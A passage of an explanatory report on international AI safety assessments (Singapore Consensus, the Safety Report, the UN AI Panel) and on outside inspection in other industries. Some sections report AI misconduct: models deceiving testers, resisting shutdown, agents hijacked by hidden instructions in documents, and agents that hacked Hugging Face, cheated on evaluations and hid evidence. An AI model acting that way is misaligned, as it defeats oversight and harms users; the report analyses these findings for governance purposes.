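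The separate estimates can't be added up, either. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they tended to happen together, it could be as low as 10%, and a policymaker would plan very differently for that.

### What the Singapore Consensus is

The first Singapore Consensus came out of a conference in April 2025 with participants from 11 countries. According to Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, a committee of eight scientists drafted it from the Safety Report and existing lists of research priorities, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's institute. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the organisers revised the draft several times until they judged that it recorded points of broad agreement. The organisers did not hold a vote, so readers cannot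 tell how many participants had doubts about a given item.

The range of participants was unusual. Researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory joined people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Staff of the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes also took part. They all spoke as individuals, so the statement doesn't commit their employers.

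A second meeting followed in May 2026, and Casper and Mindermann published the new edition in July with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* shows the two governments drifting apart that summer, yet Chinese participation grew. No large Chinese technology company was on the 2025 list of contributors, but the 2026 list includes Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Ant Group and a Chinese government research academy. Neither list includes anyone from the US federal government.

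The 2025 statement sorted research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. The 2026 edition made societal resilience a fourth main area, which means preparing society for the failures and misuse that prevention will miss. Casper and Mindermann justify the change by pointing to the growing number of incidents. They also report that new models had raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, and that freely downloadable models were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

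The other main addition is a companion report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It sets out ten principles for managing their risks, including "least privilege" (giving an agent only the access its task requires) and "interruptibility" (making sure people can stop it). The 2025 statement left out policy research. The new edition is still formally about research, but it includes a guide to the priorities for policymakers. It also says that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. If so, those incidents did not happen for lack of a better research agenda. Casper and Mindermann accept this and call for stronger incentives and accountability.

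### Why it is easier to agree on research than on risk

As Bommasani points out, people can disagree about the size of a risk and still agree on how to measure it. Someone who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both want a better test for it, one expecting the test to show that the risk is low and the other that it is high. Similarly, respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues favoured more safety research but were split on the risk of extinction.

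Conflicting interests also make it harder to agree on how high a risk is than on what to research. If experts agreed that a risk was high, somebody might have to delay a product or accept a new law. The climate panel had similar trouble over emissions figures because they affected who would bear a burden. A research priority demands little by comparison, and Tegmark and colleagues point out that much safety research gives no company a competitive edge. They compare it to aviation safety, where Boeing and Airbus share information despite being rivals because a crash hurts both.

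Participants can also agree on a list of priorities by including everyone's concerns. The 2026 priorities range from child safety and mental health to biological weapons and loss of control. Ranking them would be a much harder test of consensus, because some participants would see their topics placed below others. The Singapore Consensus is good evidence that Chinese and American scientists can work together on AI safety while their governments are at odds. It was never meant to settle how dangerous AI is, and it provides only weak evidence on that question.

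### Who stands behind these documents, and who has used them?

The US government took part in the first two editions of the Safety Report through a nominee from the Department of Commerce. The 2026 list of nominating countries matched the previous year's, except that the United States was missing. Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put their country's name to the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the content. Common Dreams' *Bucking 'Huge Consensus' at India Summit, Trump Admin Opposes Global AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that at the Indian summit that month, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The refusal may therefore have had little to do with the science.

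Even the earlier support was limited. Tegmark and colleagues describe the Safety Report as "backed by 33 governments", but that figure includes three international organisations. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. Nominating an adviser is a much smaller commitment for a government than approving a summary line by line.

The best test of the work's influence is whether laws, official guidance or company policies have used it, and there is some evidence that they have. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped shape the state's law on frontier developers, cites the Safety Report. Bengio and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the Safety Report's 2025 edition, helped draft the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In both cases, the Safety Report's influence is hard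 to separate from that of its writers. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, who worked on the California report, have also written for the Safety Report and might have given the state much the same advice without it.

Other apparent signs of influence are weaker. The press release for the 2026 edition said that its findings "will inform" the talks in India, which doesn't show that they did. The British and Indian ministers responsible for AI wrote forewords, but these don't commit their governments to anything. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated their safety frameworks in 2025, but do not claim that the Safety Report was the reason. Developers partly influenced the Singapore principles on agents, because the companion report drew on what leading developers were already doing.

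Events may influence governments more than either document has. Semafor reports that President Trump raised the possibility of further controls on AI after an OpenAI model had gone rogue and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had called for tools to slow development. His administration had earlier declined to back the Safety Report. An assessment can still matter at such a moment if it gives officials who suddenly want to act a sound account of the evidence. That would be an achievement, but it would be difficult to prove.

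### The same people, more than once

The Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and the UN Panel share some of the same people, so a government that consults all three does not get three fully independent opinions. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, helped to lead the Singapore Consensus and sits on the UN Panel. Sören Mindermann was scientific lead of the first full Safety Report and a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Stephen Casper has written for all three main editions of the Safety Report and for both Singapore statements. Four of the eight scientists on the 2025 Singapore committee had also worked on the Safety Report, as had five of the 14 on the 2026 committee. Lucia Velasco, who has written for both full editions of the Safety Report, works in the UN office headed by Amandeep Singh Gill, who was the UN's nominee to the report's advisory panel.

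The overlap exists because few people know the subject well and those who do get many invitations. It can help the writers divide the work sensibly and avoid contradicting each other by accident. But agreement between the documents is not independent confirmation. The first Singapore statement even used the Safety Report as source material, so it adds little where the two match. More signatures from the same circle would not help much, for the reasons behind the correlated-experts formula.

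Agreement within the Safety Report deserves more weight than agreement between the documents, because the report's contributors include people who disagree in public. Hinton has warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Arvind Narayanan, also a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, have argued that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. People with these different expectations helped produce a report stating that criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, so shared alarm cannot explain that statement. They could still all be wrong if the company reports they rely on were wrong, and another panel reading those reports would be unlikely to catch the mistake.

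## Is the UN scientific panel on AI independent, and has it had any effect?

The world's governments created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), as they did the IPCC, but the Panel's members decide its findings without government approval. In August 2025, governments adopted General Assembly resolution 79/325, which set the Panel's membership rules, its subject matter, and a date when they could reconsider it. The Panel's independence therefore depends partly on that resolution and partly on how much of its work outsiders can see.

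### The rules in resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the Panel's membership at 40 people, who serve for three years "in their personal capacity" and not as representatives of a government or employer. After an open call, the Secretary-General recommends a full list of members, and the Assembly appoints them. Governments may nominate candidates. UN employees cannot serve, and no more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation.

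The limit on affiliations would still allow two employees of the same AI company to serve on the panel. Morse and colleagues wanted experts with no current ties to industry or government, but the resolution does not require this. According to the UN Panel's *FAQ*, members come from the private sector as well as from universities and civil society. The open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat.

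Every candidate must make "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest", whether financial, professional or personal, and members must keep disclosing them after appointment. The resolution does not require these disclosures to be published, name a body to review them, or say when a member with a conflict must stay out of a discussion. It is stricter about voluntary contributions to the Panel, which are expected to be "made public in the interest of full transparency".

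The UN supports the Panel from its existing resources, and the resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute more. The resolution does not bar AI developers from donating.

Each year the Panel must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report based on existing research. It presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others. The resolution describes the report as "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". The Panel has taken this as permission to publish briefs separately, though it could also mean chapters of the report. Separate briefs let the Panel respond to events between annual reports. The co-chairs also hear governments' views in the General Assembly up to twice a year. A United Nations transcript records one such session on 19 June 2026, twelve days before the first report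 came out.

The resolution limits the Panel to the "non-military domain". This is a large omission for a body that assesses security, because an AI system that finds flaws in software is as useful to an army as to a criminal gang. The Panel also concluded that it could not cover military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technology.

In 2027 the Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on technology, and may decide then whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference. Governments could therefore change or end the Panel before its first members' terms expire in February 2029. The Panel's first full annual report is also due in 2027. Governments cannot edit that report, but the members will know that governments that dislike it may soon have a say in the Panel's future.

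### The vote of 117 to 2

The Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but it appointed the Panel's members by a recorded vote on 12 February 2026. The United States requested the vote and objected that the Panel was an overreach by the UN, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The list of members passed by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to UN Press. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote.

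Supporters gave different reasons. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, wanted those countries to have a fair part in shaping global AI governance, and regretted that anyone had called a vote. According to UN Press, another bloc's representative had stressed the Panel's scientific independence when the Assembly adopted the resolution the previous August. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Assembly's members that the Panel would let them all take part "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity, AP (2026) reported.

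The charge of overreach is about what the UN should do, and gives no reason to doubt the Panel's findings. The United States voted against a list of members that included two Americans, the most that the rules allow. China and Germany also have two members each. But American opposition may still weaken the Panel, which has no power to demand data and depends on what companies and governments choose to share. The US government is best placed to help because, by the Panel's own figures, US institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, and the country had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.

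### What the Panel found about safety

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, less than four months after the members first met. By then they had met in person once, for three days, and online more than 60 times. Wider consultation with outside experts was planned for later.

The report shows signs of haste. Its executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter on the economy puts the figure at roughly 60%, for the United States only, compared with 1940. An outside reviewer would probably have caught the discrepancy.

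The Panel's main safety finding is that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's means of measuring or controlling them. AI companies have largely designed the tests used to evaluate their own models' safety, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Models score almost perfectly on a growing number of public tests, but they may have memorised the answers. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and mislead the people running the test. The Panel concluded that without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance that AI is safe depends largely on "developer goodwill".

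The Panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and there is growing evidence that some have not. In the laboratory, AI systems have violated safety instructions so that they would not be shut down. Attackers can also turn agents against their users. They got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in documents or code the agents would read.

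The Panel found that having a person review an agent's work, a common response to such problems, does not automatically improve the outcome, even if the person reviews every step. It suggested assigning people to tasks that involve high uncertainty or ethical judgement, or that cannot yet be verified automatically. It also pointed out that no one has turned "human oversight" into a measurable requirement, so a developer can promise it without committing to anything specific.

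Other findings reflect the Panel's membership, which covers 37 countries. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English, and safeguards designed around American or European misuse may miss a scam that uses mobile money in East Africa. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", a dangerous error that a test in English would not reveal.

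The Panel listed examples of questions it could not yet answer with confidence, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, what it will do to jobs, and how far it helps private groups make biological weapons. There is also little evidence that governance measures work. Over 40 types of instrument exist, but few measure their own effects. The Panel's list leaves out the chance that people will lose control of AI, which is strange because the surveys of researchers show wide disagreement about extreme outcomes and the Panel itself gives no probability.

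### How broad is "broad consensus"?

According to its disclaimer, the Preliminary Report represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "not unanimous". The Panel does not say how many members must agree before it includes a finding.

The disclaimer is less informative than it seems, because it doesn't show whether members' objections are scattered or concentrated on the same findings. Suppose a report has 100 findings, and each of the 40 members accepts 90 and rejects 10. That is broad agreement by any ordinary standard, but it adds up to 400 rejections. If these are spread evenly, each finding has four opponents. If they all fall on the same 20 findings, each of those has 20 opponents, and the Panel is evenly split on a fifth of its report.

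The Panel presents disagreement better on economics. It reports both a forecast that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years and a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also contrasts a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI with almost no effect in Denmark. Readers can see how far apart the estimates are and look up their sources. The Panel offers nothing comparable on loss of control, where disagreement matters just as much to a government deciding what to do.

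### The case that the Panel has not shown its independence

A week after the report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique in Tech Policy Press. They argued that the Panel asks the public to trust its members as scientists without showing why the public should. They also wrote that the gaps they had found were not evidence of capture.

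The table compares what the resolution requires with what the public could see when they wrote.

| Subject | What the resolution requires | What was public in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' interests | Disclosure at nomination and throughout the term | No individual declarations |
| Donations | Publication of voluntary contributions | The donors' names, but no amounts or conditions |
| Disagreement among members | Nothing | A statement that no member need endorse every point |
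| Deliberations | Nothing | The number and kind of meetings |

The FAQ's answer on independence is that members must disclose their interests. Officials may have read the forms, but readers can't tell from this rule whether the member who worked on a chapter holds shares in a company the chapter discusses. Tucker and colleagues describe how other bodies handle declarations. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of individual declarations, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. The ozone treaty's technology panel publishes its members' declarations, and nothing in resolution 79/325 prevents the UN Panel from doing the same.

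The critics disclosed their own interests in a few lines. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and the critics' laboratory receives grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. Their publisher has taken money from the Omidyar Network, which also funds the Panel. Readers can take these interests into account, though they don't refute the critics' argument. The critics ask the Panel to give readers the same kind of information about itself.

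Donations from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund supported the Preliminary Report. The Panel's secretariat thanked the four donors, saying the Panel could not have done its work without them. Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth pay for a body that warns about the concentration of AI power. They would prefer a pooled fund, so that nobody could connect one donor's money with a particular piece of work. There is no sign that the donors bought influence, but without knowing the amounts, outsiders can't tell how badly the Panel would suffer if one of them left.

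Tucker and colleagues also argue that the Panel's claims about what AI can do rest heavily on developers and organisations close to them, even though the Panel warns against relying on developers' own assessments. This criticism is only partly fair, because two of the Panel's sources don't sell models. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, produced one of the critique's examples, the estimate of how fast the length of tasks that agents can complete is doubling. Epoch AI, a research group, supplied the data for the chart of test scores.

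The objection applies much more strongly to the Panel's account of AI-assisted hacking. The Panel reports that a model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from 20 or 30 to 423. The only sources it names for these discoveries are an announcement by Anthropic, which built the model, and a post by engineers at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. The discoveries may well be real, since anyone can inspect a repaired flaw. But the Panel's reference list lacks the asterisks that the Safety Report puts beside company sources.

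The Panel also relied on the Safety Report. It cites the 2026 edition, which its reference list includes under two numbers, for the "developer goodwill" conclusion and for the evidence dilemma. On these points the Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, is repeating an earlier assessment rather than confirming it.

### Independence from governments and from the UN

Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments filter the Panel's text and whether it sets its own agenda. On the first question, the Panel's FAQ states that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval" and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. The resolution likewise gives governments no right to approve or amend a report, so in this respect the Panel is more independent than the IPCC.

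The Panel is only partly independent in setting its agenda. It chooses the subjects of its briefs, but the Preliminary Report adds that the Panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Taking on such tasks need not do any harm, as the ozone panels show.

The Panel's closeness to the UN has received less attention. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the secretariat, also runs the UN's office for digital technology, which has its own policies to promote. Nine people from five UN bodies served as rapporteurs for the Preliminary Report. Three people from the UN University helped edit and draft it, although they answered to the Panel on matters of substance.

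The text favours the UN's own plans at two points. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments and developers, and it suggests that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres proposed, may help poorer countries. It is reasonable to read these passages as cautiously as a company-funded report that praises the company's product, although both ideas may be good and the panel members may have reached them unprompted. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat.

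The publicity also goes further than the science. In the press release for the report, Gill described the findings as "independently verified" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), but the Panel had reviewed existing research without repeating any of it. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He is entitled to that conclusion, but because the Panel may not prescribe policy, it would do better to publish its findings without his advice attached.

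### Does the report look at the wrong dangers?

Tucker and colleagues also object to the Panel's framing. They think it emphasizes the most advanced models and catastrophic risk, and covers the inequality and everyday harm caused by existing systems in much less depth. These priorities match the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members, and the Panel does not explain how it chose or ranked its topics.

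The report's contents only partly support this charge. Of the eight general findings in its main section, two are mostly about measuring and controlling advanced AI. The other six cover the concentration of AI development in a few firms, unequal access, countries' lack of influence, the conditions for AI to be useful, false information and human rights. The charge fits the publicity better. On its website, the Panel calls the failure of safeguards to keep up with AI the report's central warning, and The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* led with catastrophic risk. The complaint about method holds either way, because nobody outside the Panel can tell why it chose these topics and not others.

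They also object that the Panel dwells on the failings of untested governance and neglects laws already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on algorithms. They fear that this pushes governments towards improvised action, and cite a US order in June 2026 that made Anthropic switch off two models worldwide for 18 days before officials reversed it. The report came after the order, so it did not cause it.

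A government could quote the Panel's text either to defend its current law or to justify replacing it. One passage states that most of the necessary instruments already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. Another states that institutions built to oversee earlier kinds of AI do not fit AI agents.

### A brief on AI agents, two months after the event

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. On 21 September the Panel published its first thematic brief, on what the incident showed about losing control of AI. The brief was timed for the week when world leaders gathered in New York. Two months is very fast for an international scientific body, and working that quickly meant releasing the brief as an "advance unedited version".

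The UN Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. This is stronger evidence than the Preliminary Report had for its account of hacking. OpenAI had reason to play down its failures, but Hugging Face, as the victim, did not, so their disclosures are less likely to be wrong in the same way.

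The central argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of failure. An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands the request, and making it more competent usually helps. A capable system may also pursue a goal that conflicts with what its users want, which researchers call misalignment. Greater competence makes this second kind of failure worse, because the system gets better at reaching the wrong goal. In passages quoted by Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the Panel classed the incident as misalignment. The agents cheated on their evaluation and concealed the evidence, though nobody had told them to do either.

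The Panel also acknowledged a less alarming interpretation. According to the UN Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Network isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring and response all failed. If those failures fully explain what happened, better security would largely solve the problem. The Panel's more serious worry is that current training methods lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing. In that case, security that contains today's agents may not contain agents that can understand it and plan around it.

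Both explanations can be true of the same incident, and one incident cannot show how much each matters. The evidence of concealment counts against a purely technical explanation, since a badly configured network does not make an agent hide what it did. The evidence doesn't show how often training produces such behaviour.

The Panel declined to estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It added that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI will stay controllable, and that stopping these agents does not prove people could stop more capable ones. Both points are correct, but without an estimate, governments have no number to use when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

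The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, while the Safety Report reserves the term for cases where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. Agents that ran unchecked for weeks before engineers stopped them might meet the first definition but clearly not the second. Since Bengio helped to lead both documents, readers could easily assume the term means the same thing in each.

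The brief notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. It describes methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options but makes no recommendations. The UN's own news service nonetheless presented the brief as a demand for stronger safeguards, in a story that Global Issues republished as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

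### From Geneva to the Secretary-General's November call

The Panel was to present the Preliminary Report to governments at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the report's first formal use. This gave the Panel a guaranteed audience, which the assessment of farming never had. But delegates had less than a week to study the report, and the Dialogue cannot make rules. The only written result the resolution requires from the first meeting is a summary by its two co-chairs.

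When the brief appeared in September, Guterres issued a statement supporting it and encouraged experts from leading AI companies and AI safety institutes to engage further. The same day, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* credits the leadership of Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, and reports that the declaration pointed to the need for an independent supervisory body. Guterres also noted a call for governments to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reached certain levels of capability.

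The Panel's brief probably did not prompt the declaration by 22 countries. Governments rarely agree on a text in a few hours, so the countries had probably settled theirs before the brief came out. They and the Panel were more likely responding to the same events.

On 23 November Guterres went further and called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). This is close to what he had discussed when he welcomed the Panel's brief, so the Panel's work may have strengthened his case. However, his support is weak evidence of the Panel's influence, because he recommended its members, his official coordinates its secretariat, and he had been urging governments to act since the day of its first report.

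All of these are citations of the Panel, endorsements of it, or calls for action after it published. None is a law, a treaty or a change in how a company tests its models. Better evidence would be a government changing a draft rule and citing one of the Panel's findings as the reason, particularly a finding it had resisted. A company giving outside evaluators more access because of the "developer goodwill" finding would also count.

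The second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, is the first meeting designed to produce more than a summary. Its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, and the results will inform the review that could change or end the Panel. Anyone will then be able to compare what governments agree on with what the Panel reported, including on questions where the United States or China would prefer a different answer.

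## When has outside inspection worked in other industries, and when has it failed?

The UN Panel wanted AI to be independently assessed, as medicines and aircraft are. Inspectors in such industries have a mixed record. A French company with a European safety certificate filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and American regulators approved an airliner model that had two crashes in less than five months. Most of what we know about why inspection fails comes from studying such disasters. In one case, though, researchers changed the rules for a random half of the inspected firms and measured the difference.

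### An experiment on pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in its waste water and smoke, and sends the results to the state regulator. On paper, an auditor could lose its licence for a false report, and a factory that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity.

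A factory could shop around for a lenient auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

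With the regulator's help, the researchers ran an experiment in 2009 and 2010 on all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They left 240 under the old system and moved 233 to a new one, which assigned each factory a random auditor it could not replace. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

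If each report has an independent one-in-five chance of being re-checked, an auditor who fakes ten reports has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every re-check.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers re-checked a sample of factories under both systems. Under the old system, auditors had reported nearly 85% of readings as within the legal limits, but the engineers found that only about 56% were. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the re-checks. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

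Under the new system the gap shrank to about 5 points, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories under the new one. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

Six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). This estimate is much less certain than the one for false reports. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, and the drop shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters.

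Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Truthful reports led a factory to cut its pollution only if it had reason to expect a serious penalty.

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the factories got them all together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so there was no comparison group. The changes probably also depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring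 in business.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers who did the re-checks might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Pollution is also unusually easy to audit, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later. When an inspector judges whether a new and complicated product is safe, there is often no such measurement to check the judgment against.

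### Four other inspection systems

Evidence about the other cases comes mainly from official inquiries and lawsuits, which can establish in detail what people did but not what would have happened under different rules. The cases are also well known because of how they turned out, so they are weak evidence of how often inspection fails.

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay investors. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified the breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) in France. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do part of the certification work for the 737 MAX. American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants.

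| | Credit ratings before 2008 | PIP implants | Boeing 737 MAX | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose and paid the inspector | The seller of the investment | The manufacturer | Boeing hired and paid the staff who did the FAA's delegated work | All nuclear companies jointly, in proportion to their reactors |
| Access | Mainly data from the seller | No general duty to make surprise visits, test implants or read business records | Boeing's staff worked inside the company; the FAA relied on what Boeing disclosed | Plant data in advance, then two weeks on site |
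| Standard | The agency's own grades | EU rules for medical devices | Federal aviation rules | "Excellence", beyond what the law requires |
| What a bad finding could lead to | The seller could try another agency | No certificate, so no sales in the EU | No approval, but FAA managers sometimes overruled their experts | Pressure from other companies, dearer insurance and, at worst, a shutdown |
| Outcome | Most top-rated mortgage securities fell to junk | Thousands of women received suspect implants | 346 deaths | Better safety figures, with at least one serious lapse |

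### Who can take their business elsewhere?

Until the 1929 crash, investors paid the rating agencies. Since 1970, the seller of a bond or other security has paid for its rating, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by a US Senate subcommittee. In the years before 2008, the two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, gave their top grade, AAA, to securities built from home loans. From July 2007, they downgraded the vast majority of those AAA securities to junk. The majority report of the official inquiry into the crisis called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", as quoted in Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*.

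Mary Schapiro, soon to be the chief US securities regulator, told senators in 2009 that payment by the seller was "at the heart of the conflict problem" (Demos' *Reforming the Rating Agencies*). But sellers had been paying for 37 years when the downgrades began, so payment alone can't explain why the system broke down when it did. The Senate subcommittee also blamed inaccurate models, too few staff, the agencies' fight for market share and pressure from investment banks. It added that government rules restricted some financial institutions to highly rated securities, so buyers wanted high grades too, and making investors pay again would not have changed that.

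Better evidence on whether ratings depend on who pays for them comes from Strobl and Xia, two economists cited by Duflo and colleagues. They compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Because both agencies rated the same companies, the difference can't be due to one agency rating safer firms, though the study was not an experiment.

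Credit ratings also show how much trust can exceed reliability. The chair of the Senate inquiry said in a 2010 statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that ordinary investors had trusted the agencies for a hundred years, and that pension funds and universities had also relied on them. Even these large investors did not see the problem until the agencies issued downgrades.

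INPO shows that an industry can pay for its own inspection without the same result. The companies share the cost, and no plant can hire a more lenient inspector. This makes INPO more like the central fund in Gujarat than a rating agency. The problem seems to be the inspected firm's freedom to hire a different inspector.

### Inspecting what the company chooses to show

PIP also commissioned its own inspector, TÜV Rheinland, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) notes. In 2010 it emerged that PIP had been using low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical silicone (Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017)). PIP went bankrupt, and patients sued TÜV Rheinland. But the court rulings are mostly about what TÜV Rheinland should have looked for, and do not establish that it was lenient with PIP because PIP was a customer.

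The first courts to rule disagreed on liability. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts found it not liable (National Law Review, *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*). One German court found that the company had not breached its duty of care (CMS, 2017). The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers exist to protect patients, but it left liability to national courts (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). The court also ruled that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although it must investigate if there is evidence of a problem.

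That rule is a poor defence against fraud. A company that hides its silicone purchases also hides the evidence that would trigger an investigation, so a certifier could follow the rule and miss the fraud for years. The Gujarat re-checks did not have this weakness, because the engineers came unannounced and took their own samples. The PIP case heavily influenced the EU's later revision of its device rules, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017).

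The people who inspected the 737 MAX had plenty of access, but the regulator above them lacked some of the information. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157 (JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020)). Investigators focused on MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down.

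A committee of the US House of Representatives investigated the Boeing 737 Max for 18 months. Its report found that Boeing had failed to classify the MCAS software as critical to safety, and had played down its novelty to avoid closer scrutiny by the FAA and a requirement for more pilot training (quoted by Good Morning America). The committee also found that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts, a problem that better information would not have solved (Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*). The report blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the committee's press release, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, so its findings are those of a political body, not a court.

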